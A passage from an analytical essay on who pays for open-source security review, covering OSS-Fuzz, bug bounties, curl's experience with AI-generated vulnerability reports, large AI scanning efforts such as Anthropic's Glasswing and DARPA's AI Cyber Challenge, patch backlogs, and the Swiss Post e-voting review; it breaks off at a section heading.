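However, 26 vulnerabilities is few compared with the 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix by then, and AI-written harnesses can also produce false alarms. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), a system called HarnessAgent produced 15 true positives and 43 false crashes, so only about a quarter of the crashes were real. Many of the false crashes occurred because the harness misused the library. For example, if a harness gives a function a size of 100 bytes for a 10-byte block of memory,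 the program will crash because of a mistake in the harness.

This weakens one of the best features of OSS-Fuzz's reports, because a crash no longer shows that the project's own code is at fault. A maintainer who didn't write the harness has to study it to find out whether the fault lies there or in the project. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes. GitHub has since published its own AI-driven fuzzing workflow.

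### The work that remains

OSS-Fuzz tries 10 trillion inputs a day, which nobody could do by hand, so it has mostly added a kind of review that didn't exist before. It has probably replaced some human work too. Auditors don't need to spend expensive days looking for memory errors that a fuzzer can find overnight, and maintainers don't have to recheck old bugs after every change.

AI models that read code directly haven't made fuzzing redundant. Over six months, Google found 37 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine with its fuzzer and 45 with its AI system. The two sets overlapped by only 25 percent, although Groß (2026) estimated in *Fuzzers vs. AI* that the true overlap was closer to 60 percent.

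Computing time has done much less to replace the people who fix the code. Maintainers now lack fixes more than anything else, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) argue in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. Google's fifth step, fixing the bugs, was still missing when it announced the 26 vulnerabilities, and it is hard to automate well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading AI models of mid-2026 to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models often repaired only some of the affected code, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and a simple overflow like the one in the luggage program is far easier to fix than those six. But somebody who knows the project still has to decide whether to accept each fix, and Google's free computing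 doesn't pay for that person's time.

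## Bug bounties and the record of the curl project

Bug bounties, like Google's fuzzing, mostly pay for finding flaws and leave the fixing to maintainers. An auditor is paid for 100 hours of work even if they find no flaws, but a bounty hunter who finds none in that time gets nothing. Intigriti, which runs bounties for other organisations, advertises this as a saving in *How The European Commission helped secure open source software communities*, because the customer pays only for unique flaws and not for testing time.

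Suppose the publisher of the imaginary certificate library offers $5,000 for finding the faulty loop. Twenty hunters each spend 50 hours looking, and each has a 10 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. The publisher gets 1,000 hours of searching for at most $5,000, which would buy only 50 hours from an auditor who charges $100 an hour. But only the first hunter to report the flaw gets the money, so each earns about $220 on average, or little more than $4 an hour, and most would do better to look elsewhere.

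A bounty also pays only for reported flaws, so hunters have no reason to record which code they read. Twenty hunters may all have searched the same easy file. If no reports arrive, the publisher can't tell whether the hunters found nothing or never looked. An audit report at least lists what the auditors examined.

The Internet Bug Bounty, run by the bounty company HackerOne, is a shared fund that has paid rewards for flaws found in many open projects for more than a decade. Software companies finance it, and it has awarded over $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The fund pays only after the maintainers have confirmed, fixed and disclosed a flaw. The finder gets 80 percent of the reward and the project gets 20 percent for triaging the report and writing the fix, but the project gets nothing for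 checking reports that turn out to be wrong.

HackerOne (2026) paused new submissions to the bounty fund on 27 March, explaining that AI had made flaws easier to find and that projects couldn't fix them as quickly as they were found. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, had relied on the fund since 2016 and had no budget to replace it. The project still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

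### Why hunters move on

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) used HackerOne's public records to test a version of Linus's Law. It studied 35 bounty programs from December 2013 to February 2016. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a program's launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a program produces about 40 percent as many discoveries per month after ten months as it did after one.

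The number of flaws discovered through a bounty program grew in proportion to h^1.10, where h is the number of hunters, so programs with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many discoveries. But hunters choose where to look, and if they favor the programs with the most flaws, the same pattern would appear even if each extra hunter added very little. The result therefore does not necessarily support Raymond or contradict the earlier calculation, in which extra reviewers mostly find the same easy flaws.

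The researchers also worked out why a hunter would leave. They multiplied a hunter's total reward after k discoveries by how often hunters get that far. Within one bounty:

k^1.40 × k^−1.85 = k^−0.45

Within one program, the total reward by the tenth discovery is about 25 times what it was for the first, but a hunter is about 71 times less likely to reach it, so the expected payoff is only 35 percent as high. For someone who hunts across many programs, the total reward after k discoveries grows as k^1.24, while the probability of making that many falls as k^−1.05. The expected payoff therefore grows as k^0.19 and is about 55 percent higher by the tenth discovery. This gives hunters a good reason to find the easy flaws in one program and then move on to the next.

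Bounty hunters apparently move to new programs. Each new bounty launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month for each existing bounty. Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new hunters instead of trying to keep the old ones, because each person brings different skills and soon runs out of flaws they can find. Companies such as Twitter ran some of these bounties for their own services, so the numbers may not apply to open-source libraries. The incentives are probably worse for an old library that many people have already searched.

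### The EU's 15 bounties

The European Union tried bounties on open code after its disappointing audit of Apache. Its second project, EU-FOSSA 2, paid for flaws in 15 programs, including the password manager KeePass and the media player VLC. Two groups of bounty companies handled the reports, and European Commission's *EU-FOSSA 2* (2020) gives their results:

| | Intigriti and Deloitte | HackerOne | Total |
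|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | 249 | 384 | 633 |
| Bugs accepted | 57 | 138 | 195 |
| Critical or high | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Rewards | €111,470 | €89,400 | €200,870 |

The rewards come to about €1,000 per accepted bug and €7,700 per critical or high one, while OSTIF's audits in 2025 cost about $12,000 per bug and $175,000 per critical or high one. But the rewards were a small part of the €1.16 million that the EU spent on the security-testing part of the project, which also covered events where developers fixed bugs together and improvements to Drupal, a system for running websites. Counting all of that spending gives an upper limit of about €5,900 per accepted bug and €44,000 per critical or high one. Neither figure includes any unpaid time that maintainers spent on the 438 reports that were not accepted.

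The Commission cancelled its planned code reviews because it thought bounties worked better. It based this judgment partly on its first project, which included the audit that van Gulik criticised, so it may have been comparing bounties with an unusually bad audit.

The bounties uncovered a flaw over 20 years old in PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers, and the developers of the file-transfer program FileZilla put in their own money to keep their bounty going, according to The Daily Swig's *EU-funded vulnerability disclosure platform paid out more than $220k over 18 months*. But Intigriti and Deloitte warned the Commission that libraries attract few hunters, who prefer complete applications where they can be creative. OpenSSL is one such library. The companies also needed the maintainers' goodwill to check reports, although the maintainers hadn't asked for the bounties.

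### curl and its paid audits

The networking tool curl has been through nearly every kind of review. People use it as a command to transfer data over the internet, and other programs do the same through its library, libcurl. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that it has 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Stenberg lists seven people on its security team in his slides (2026).

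The first audit was Stenberg's idea. In *curl security audit* (2016), he explained that curl had recently had several security problems and he felt the team might be missing something. Mozilla, where he then worked, paid the German company Cure53 to do the audit. Its five testers spent 20 days and reported 23 issues, nine of them security flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Mozilla's *MOSS/Secure Open Source/Completed* lists four of the issues as high severity, five as medium, nine as low and five as informational. Eight of the flaws led to public advisories. The auditors still had a positive overall impression of curl's security.

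Six years after the audit, Stenberg (2022), in *The 2022 curl security audit*, counted 71 more vulnerabilities that the project had fixed since then, 42 of which were already in the code Cure53 audited. So the auditors had found eight of at least 50 vulnerabilities, or no more than 16 percent. That is a harsh measure of a 20-day audit, because some of the 42 may have been outside its scope and OSS-Fuzz had been testing curl continuously since 2017. But few audited projects have published such a count, and this one suggests that dozens of flaws can remain in code that good auditors have judged positively.

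Trail of Bits did the next audit in 2022, with an OpenSSF grant that OSTIF arranged. Its report, *cURL* (2022), records nine and a half weeks of effort and 14 issues: two high, five low, five informational and two of undetermined severity. One of the high-severity issues was a memory error that could occur when curl connected through an intermediate server. Stenberg reported that the audit led to two CVEs. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund paid for a smaller audit, of curl's code for the web protocol HTTP/3. That audit produced two informational findings and some new fuzz tests, according to OSTIF's *curl audit complete*.

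### The end of the bounty

The project had started paying for reports of flaws in April 2019, with HackerOne's help. Large companies that shipped curl in their products didn't contribute. In an older post, Stenberg described one company that promised to help fund larger rewards for flaws that affected it, but he said none ever did. The project, as curl's publisher, therefore mostly funded the bounty itself, even though it gave its code away.

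Stenberg closed curl's bug bounty on 31 January 2026 to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting" (*The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). People had been submitting AI-written reports, many of which described flaws that didn't exist. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

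If an AI model can write a plausible report in five minutes, and one report in 200 earns $1,000, the sender makes an average of $5 per report, or $60 an hour, without knowing anything about the code. If the maintainers need two hours to check each report, they spend 400 hours to get one real flaw. Bounty hunters risk their own time on a fruitless search, but a false report takes up the maintainers' time, and AI made false reports almost effortless to produce.

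At the same time, the project moved its security reports to GitHub. It later decided that this had been a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026), but it did not bring back the rewards.

### AI tools that found real flaws

Useful AI reports began arriving months before the bounty closed. According to Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers*, the first came from Google's Big Sleep team on 11 August 2025. In September a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with a tool called ZeroPath. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from the list. The rest were false alarms, points they disagreed with, or details too minor to bother with. Rogers then sent 47 more and another 158, and Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE sent about 20.

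This surprised Stenberg, because the project already ran several conventional code scanners and fixed everything they reported. Those scanners have to build a program before they can analyse it, and curl can be built for so many different computers and with so many different libraries that nobody can scan every version. The AI tools read the source code directly, so they could check parts that other scanners had hardly touched.

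They also knew how the code was supposed to behave. One report concerned TFTP, a simple protocol that sends a file in numbered blocks. A correct program accepts blocks only from the server's address, but curl accepted the next block from any address and then continued the transfer with that address. If a server had sent blocks 1 and 2, a stranger on the same network could send a fake block 3 and take over the rest of the file. Fuzzing would probably miss this mistake, as it missed OpenVPN's. Another report described a small memory leak that had been in the code for over a decade, so both large audits had missed it.

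By May 2026, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 fixes. Stenberg thought a dozen or more of these were for vulnerabilities with CVEs.

### The Mythos scan

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding flaws to release to the public. It gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing and offered open projects access through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted but never received access, so someone with access scanned curl for him. He described the results in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

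The report, which he received on 6 May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. After several hours, the security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 bugs that Mythos hadn't classed as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms.

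Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, but one scan of curl was weak evidence for that. Earlier AI tools had already helped remove hundreds of the easier bugs, so a much better model could still have found fewer, as he partly acknowledged. He had better grounds for saying that projects that had never used such tools would probably find a huge number of flaws.

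### More than one report a day

Later that spring, curl was getting more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. False reports had practically stopped. Most of the new reports were detailed and much more accurate, so the maintainers couldn't dismiss them quickly. For each one, Stenberg had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find when the flaw had entered the code, draft a public advisory and correspond with the finder. He already typically worked 50 hours a week on curl. In *The pressure* he wrote that he was now working more than ever, that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and that he worried about his teammates.

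The curl team took July off from security reports. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg told people who found vulnerabilities to wait until 3 August to report them, and promised that customers with paid support contracts would still get help. He wrote that if there was an emergency, the team would read about it in August.

No emergency occurred. Stenberg recalled in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to neglected work, such as reviewing new features. No company bought a support contract to get cover for the month. He took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried, but free riding would explain it equally well.

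The pause delayed the work but did not reduce it. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the version released in early September fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl, and the next one, in October, fixed 22. One of the 22 was curl's first high-severity flaw in three years, so the team released the October version early.

### Forty-five flaws in one email

Luna Tong of Anthropic found the high-severity flaw with OSS Scanner, a new service that scans open projects for free. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and his other autumn posts, the flaw was in how curl uploads files. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl released a piece of memory but kept its address. curl might later store data from the server at that address and then treat the data as its own. In the worst case, the server could run its own code on the user's computer,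 though Stenberg thought a crash was far more likely.

The Mythos report in May had found no memory errors. If this one was already in the code, Mythos missed it, and a later Anthropic scan found it within about four months. Either way, Stenberg's sceptical verdict on Mythos is weak evidence of what AI scanning could do by autumn.

At the end of October a curl maintainer, Max Dymond, enrolled the project in OSS Scanner. Early on 5 November an automated email arrived that claimed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low, and listed 23 ordinary bugs as well. The maintainers judged the 45 claims as follows:

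| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing, so Anthropic's scanner did much better than the 11 percent confirmation rate suggests. It was good at finding mistakes but bad at judging whether they mattered for security. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the share they confirmed.

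Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to read a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when Stenberg wrote about them. He said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

By then the project had changed how it handled reports. Since 26 October it had asked finders to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help to assess and fix them. Stenberg admitted that this gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users get the fix. He hoped for help from the many researchers who already used AI to search each newly announced fix for related mistakes. The team had considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but under CVE rules somebody else could then have assigned the CVEs.

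In November 2026, Stenberg counted 81 vulnerabilities that the project had confirmed so far that year, compared with 71 that it had fixed in the six years between the first two audits.

### Who paid for the reports?

After January 2026, reports rose to a record and the share of worthless ones fell. If payment were what mainly attracted reviewers, the number of reports should have fallen. This counts against the simple view that openness brings little review and money brings more.

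Ending the bounty probably didn't cause the rise. AI models improved greatly in the same few months, and Stenberg saw a similar rise on the security teams of other projects. The better models may also explain why the false reports stopped, though removing the reward must have discouraged them too. Nobody can tell from curl alone how many more good reports a bounty would have attracted.

The models made reviewing take far less work, which should bring more reviewers, as in Diekmann's game. But the most productive known finders were paid. Google and Anthropic employed some of them. AISLE's engineers worked on curl for about a year and wrote several dozen changes to the code. Their work led to 35 CVEs, more than any other person or group has found in curl, and Stenberg published it as curl's fifth official outside audit. There is no sign that curl paid for it. AISLE sells security tools and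 wrote about its results on its own blog, so it presumably got useful publicity from finding flaws in such famous software. It is much less clear who paid for the hundreds of other reports, and some of the finders may have been unpaid.

The curl project stopped paying people to find vulnerabilities, and other organisations paid for much of that work instead, but their money didn't cover triage. If handling a report takes four hours, one report a day means 28 hours of work a week on top of development. Support contracts fund some of the maintainers to work on curl full time. Stenberg wanted many more companies to contribute so that the project could hire developers to share the load, but he didn't expect them to. He wrote that he was jealous of projects that had shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them had then received enough money to hire several engineers.

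## Scanning by AI models, and who pays for it

The reports that reached curl in 2026 were a small part of a larger effort. AI companies, security start-ups and the US government have been paying to run AI models over much of the most widely used open code. The models have found flaws far faster than maintainers can fix them, and some had been in public code for more than 25 years.

### How a model reviews code

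Suppose someone runs a model on the imaginary certificate library. The model reads the code, and usually the documentation, to work out what each part is for. In the part that checks certificate chains, it finds the loop that stops after four signatures, although a chain can have more. It hypothesizes that the library will accept a forged chain of five. To test this, it writes a short program that builds such a chain and passes it to the library. If the library accepts the forgery, the model writes a report and attaches the program as proof. Otherwise, it revises the hypothesis or moves on.

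Unlike a fuzzer, the model compares what the code does with what it is meant to do, so it can catch a mistake that never makes the program fail. It also needs far fewer attempts. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI has been particularly useful for finding such logic mistakes. But a model can misjudge what the code is meant to do, as when the Mythos scan listed curl's documented behaviour as a vulnerability.

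Scanning large projects takes more organisation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's scanning, describes tools that map the code, pick out the parts an attacker is likely to target, run many copies of the model at once, then triage the results and write reports.

OpenSSL disclosed a flaw of this kind in June 2026. When a certificate issuer replaces its root certificate, it signs the new root with the old root's key so that other computers can check the replacement. Because of a typo, OpenSSL used the new certificate instead of the old root, which made the check useless. An attacker who already had certain credentials could have substituted their own root. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits the discovery to Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, who presumably used one of the company's models.

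### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that defenders could search important software before attackers had models as capable as Mythos. About 50 partners use Mythos on their own products, which is close to publisher-paid review. Within a month they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of these results because Anthropic's public figures leave out what partners find and quietly fix in their own software (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

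Anthropic also scans open projects it doesn't own, which counts as third-party funding, and publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Six outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94.2 percent, to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629.

The 94.2 percent doesn't describe what maintainers receive, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to them without the outside check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. The firms also count a flaw as real even if somebody else has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance when the program hardly ever runs the affected code. Most of the reports curl received from Anthropic's scanner in November described real bugs, but few described vulnerabilities.

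The firms agreed with the model's severity rating for 88 percent of the 1,868 findings that Anthropic compared. But they downgraded 44 percent of the findings that the model had rated critical (132 of 302).

### Why so few patches?

Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, posted an early version of the dashboard's totals to a security mailing list. The table combines the figures in Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic's May update with those from November:

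| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Both shares are low partly because many of the reports were new. Suppose a scanner reports 1,000 flaws at the end of every month, and maintainers fix 60 percent of each batch exactly three months later. At the end of the fourth month, the scanner has reported 4,000 flaws and maintainers have fixed 600, all from the first batch. The patch rate is 15 percent, although maintainers will eventually fix 60 percent of the flaws.

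But new reports can't explain all of it. By 2 November, every report that Anthropic had sent by 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, maintainers had fixed only 39 percent of them. The true share is probably lower, because some patches must have been for newer reports. By contrast, maintainers fixed about 71 percent of OSS-Fuzz's bugs within 90 days. Anthropic may be missing some patches, since maintainers don't always announce them, but it would have to be missing a great many to explain the difference.

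Maintainers had responded to 71 percent of the reports, so they weren't simply ignoring them. In May some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic wrote then that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported, and the average presumably leaves out the unpatched ones.

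### DARPA's planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws are in the code that Anthropic scans, so its results can't show what share the models find. DARPA, the research agency that once funded Sardonix, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in copies of real open projects. Teams built systems that had to find and patch the flaws without human help.

In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent. These results are combined across teams, so each system probably did worse on its own. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

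Computing and model use for the AIxCC final came to $359,000, or about $152 for each successful task, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That excludes two years of the teams' work and $8.5 million in prizes for the top three. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 worth of access to their models.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. Woeste recounts in *Hack to the Future* that OSTIF arranged for Ada Logics to check these before anyone reported them, and that the firm reproduced 27. Some turned out not to matter, because the code had since changed or because the project didn't treat that kind of bug as a security problem. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of them, but nobody had fixed it.

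DARPA then offered the finalists more money to find and fix flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. That is close to the $12,000 per finding that OSTIF's audits cost in 2025, though DARPA's figure covers only the prizes, not anything else the teams spent.

### OpenSSL's old flaws

OpenSSL is a good place to look for what earlier reviewers missed, because auditors, fuzzers and outside researchers had all searched it since Heartbleed.

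AISLE, the start-up whose engineers found dozens of flaws in curl, began scanning OpenSSL in August 2025 and reported three vulnerabilities within about a week. In January 2026 OpenSSL published twelve more, all found by AISLE. One was high severity, and three had been in the code since 1998–2000. By April AISLE had found 20, and OpenSSL had adopted its fixes for ten of them, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. Fort works for AISLE, which sells the system, but OpenSSL's maintainers decided which reports to accept, so these numbers are more reliable than a company's count of its own unconfirmed findings.

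Other teams found some of the same flaws as AISLE. AISLE reported one on 6 January, and Anthropic reported the same one 63 days later. OpenSSL released the fix in April, so an attacker with a similar tool would have had about three months to find and exploit the flaw. AISLE found five of the seven flaws that OpenSSL published that month, and other teams had independently found at least three of those five.

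That overlap allows a test of the formula that estimates how many flaws two reviewers have both missed. AISLE found five of the April flaws, everyone else together also found five, and three were on both lists. The formula gives 5 × 5 / 3, or about eight flaws in total, so only one should have remained. Two months later OpenSSL published at least 14 more, all of which were already in the code in April. The estimate was far too low, probably because different teams tend to find the same easy flaws first.

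OpenSSL averaged about seven vulnerabilities a year in 2017–2019, but a single release on 1 December 2026 fixed 16, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Thirteen were of low severity. Five of those thirteen were in QUIC, a fairly new part of the library, so they are weak evidence about the older audits.

OpenSSL had therefore contained many more flaws than its audits suggested, but the project rated most of the newly found ones as low severity. Earlier reviewers may have missed them because only unusual settings or input trigger them, and because looking for such flaws by hand was rarely worth the time.

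Anthropic's results for wolfSSL, a library that does the same job in billions of devices, are more worrying. One flaw, much like the loop in the imaginary library, would have let an attacker forge certificates and pass off a fake website as a bank's. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 13 public CVEs for wolfSSL.

OpenAI has tested its system on the Linux kernel, which many good engineers had already examined. One run cost $1.2 million and produced 948 working exploits that give an attacker full control of a computer, according to Markovic (2026) in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*. That is about $1,270 per exploit, although several exploits may use the same flaw. The system also wrote a patch for each flaw. Google's AI programme Big Sleep sent curl its first useful AI report, and another Google programme, CodeMender, uses AI to write fixes.

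### Doubts about the numbers

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release details. He also said it was untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models, and a reader replied that he couldn't know this without the missing data either. Schneier wasn't dismissing AI review in general, since in February he had agreed with AISLE that its OpenSSL results were what AI security research looks like when it works (Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*).

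Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since they would help attackers. As a partial solution, its dashboard has a public ledger of hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from a text. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different hash. Anthropic publishes the hash of a finding now and the finding itself after the disclosure period. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. But until then, nobody can tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, fewer than a fifth of the candidates.

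Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has used the ledger to argue that Glasswing burdens maintainers with unimpressive findings. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 findings marked as fixed. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported nearly 12,000 more candidates but only 15 more fixes. The ledger also listed 1,654 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn.

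Cornelißen compared these claims with the dashboard and concluded that some were fair and others rested on a misreading. The fix rate of 0.6 percent comes from dividing 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, including roughly 33,000 that maintainers couldn't have fixed because Anthropic had never sent them to maintainers. Anthropic counts 629 patches in total, nearly three times as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

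The duplicates are a better reason for criticism. If all 1,654 were among the 6,009 findings that the outside firms confirmed, only 4,355 were both real and new. That would be 68 percent of the findings the firms checked, compared with the 94 percent they confirmed. A duplicate still takes up a maintainer's time if Anthropic notices it only after sending the report.

All the companies in this argument have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sells a scanning product, Claude Security, and gets publicity from large numbers. AISLE sells its scanner, and VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude and find only trivial bugs, while its own tool is free. The number of accepted fixes is the hardest figure to inflate, because a maintainer has to agree that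 the code needed changing.

### Paying for triage and repair

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported an average of 21 flaws a day to open projects, and their maintainers patched about three a day. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. More than 31,000 candidates were still waiting for the outside firms to check them, and Anthropic says it also has many confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report.

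Companies that fix their own code patch vulnerabilities faster than open projects do. Anthropic's customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks last spring, while Anthropic knew of only 97 patches for the flaws it had reported to open projects. Anthropic said much of the difference arose because open projects usually depend on volunteer maintainers, who have to coordinate each disclosure.

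Smaller scanning efforts have had a larger share of their reports fixed. FuzzingBrain, a system from DARPA's contest, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers patched 36 of them, or 58 percent. It averaged about two flaws per project, compared with seven in Anthropic's scan. The smaller workload may partly explain the higher fix rate, though FuzzingBrain's reports may also have been older or easier to fix.

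AI can write patches too, but somebody has to check them. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that researchers reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20 to 40 percent were wrong even though they had passed every automated test. A bad patch for the certificate library might make the loop stop after five signatures instead of four. The library would then reject the forged chain of five, as the test requires, but still accept a forged chain of six.

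Delays in patching are also becoming more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. An open project may reveal such clues when it publishes the code for a fix, before most users have installed it.

Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript projects. He helps run the service that assigns CVEs for the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many of these projects. The service followed curl's example and closed for almost three weeks from 17 September, but it still published 34 CVEs that month, its highest monthly total so far.

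In March 2026 seven organisations gave $12.5 million to help with this problem (Linux Foundation, 2026). They were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, so several of the donors make the models that produce the reports. OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega manage the money, which is meant to give maintainers expert help and better tools for triaging and fixing flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned in the announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem, but he expected OpenSSF to help overworked maintainers process the reports.

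Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. Some of that money paid for two security engineers who work on the programming language Python and its package collection, PyPI. In *Open Source Security*, Zhou explains that PyPI had offered two-factor authentication, which makes accounts harder to hijack, since 2019, but few people used it until one of the engineers began persuading them. Now every account that publishes a package has it. Zhou manages open-source funding at Amazon Web Services, one of the donors, but her example is persuasive because PyPI already had the tool and lacked only someone with the time to get people to use it.

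The new money won't last long if reports keep arriving at this rate. If handling a report takes four hours at $100 an hour, $12.5 million would cover at most 31,250 reports. Anthropic's models alone had produced more candidates than that by November.

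## Cases where experts reviewed without payment from the publisher

Cryptographers often attack published designs without payment from the publisher. Most are academics, so a university or a research fund pays for their time, but nobody has to commission the work. In early 2019, for example, Swiss Post's e-voting system underwent a paid test and an uncommissioned review within weeks of each other, and the uncommissioned review found the serious flaws.

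### Two reviews of one voting system

Four Swiss cantons let some of their citizens vote over the internet with a system from Swiss Post, the national postal company. The software company Scytl had developed it. Swiss Post wanted approval for a new version that cantons could offer to all their voters. Federal rules required it to publish the source code and allowed anyone to examine the code and publish studies of it.

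Swiss Post released the code on 7 February 2019 but added its own conditions. According to *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, people who signed up for access had to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last communication with the owners about it. A long correspondence could therefore have delayed publication for months.

The paid test ran from 25 February to 24 March. Swiss Post offered between CHF 100 and CHF 50,000 per report, and the federal and cantonal governments contributed CHF 250,000 to the costs. The official account, the Bundeskanzlei's *Vote électronique* (2019), gives the results. Of the 3,186 people who registered, 80 sent in a total of 173 reports. The organisers accepted 16, all about departures from good security practice, and Swiss Post paid CHF 2,000 for them. Nobody broke into the system or changed a vote.

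Sarah Jamie Lewis, who ran the non-profit Open Privacy Research Society, Olivier Pereira of UCLouvain in Belgium and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne reviewed the code of Swiss Post's voting system. Lewis (2019) recalls in *How Not To Secure An Election* that they teamed up after breaking different parts of the system. They refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement but told Swiss Post what they had found as a courtesy. They worked from an unofficial copy of the code, which researchers with official access confirmed was genuine.

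Lewis's team published its first flaw in Swiss Post's e-voting system on 12 March, 33 days after the code came out. Rolf Haenni, an e-voting researcher in Bern, also published an undetectable attack on the system that month. The paid test covered only attacks on the running system, so flaws found by reading the code didn't qualify. Swiss Post later gave Lewis's team CHF 5,000, more than it had paid for all 16 accepted reports combined.

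The review still cost money. A Belgian research fund and the European Union supported Pereira's work, for example. The Bundeskanzlei also suspects that media coverage of the paid test drew more people to the source code. If so, the governments' CHF 250,000 bought some attention for the code, even though the prizes didn't cover it.

### How to fake an honest shuffle

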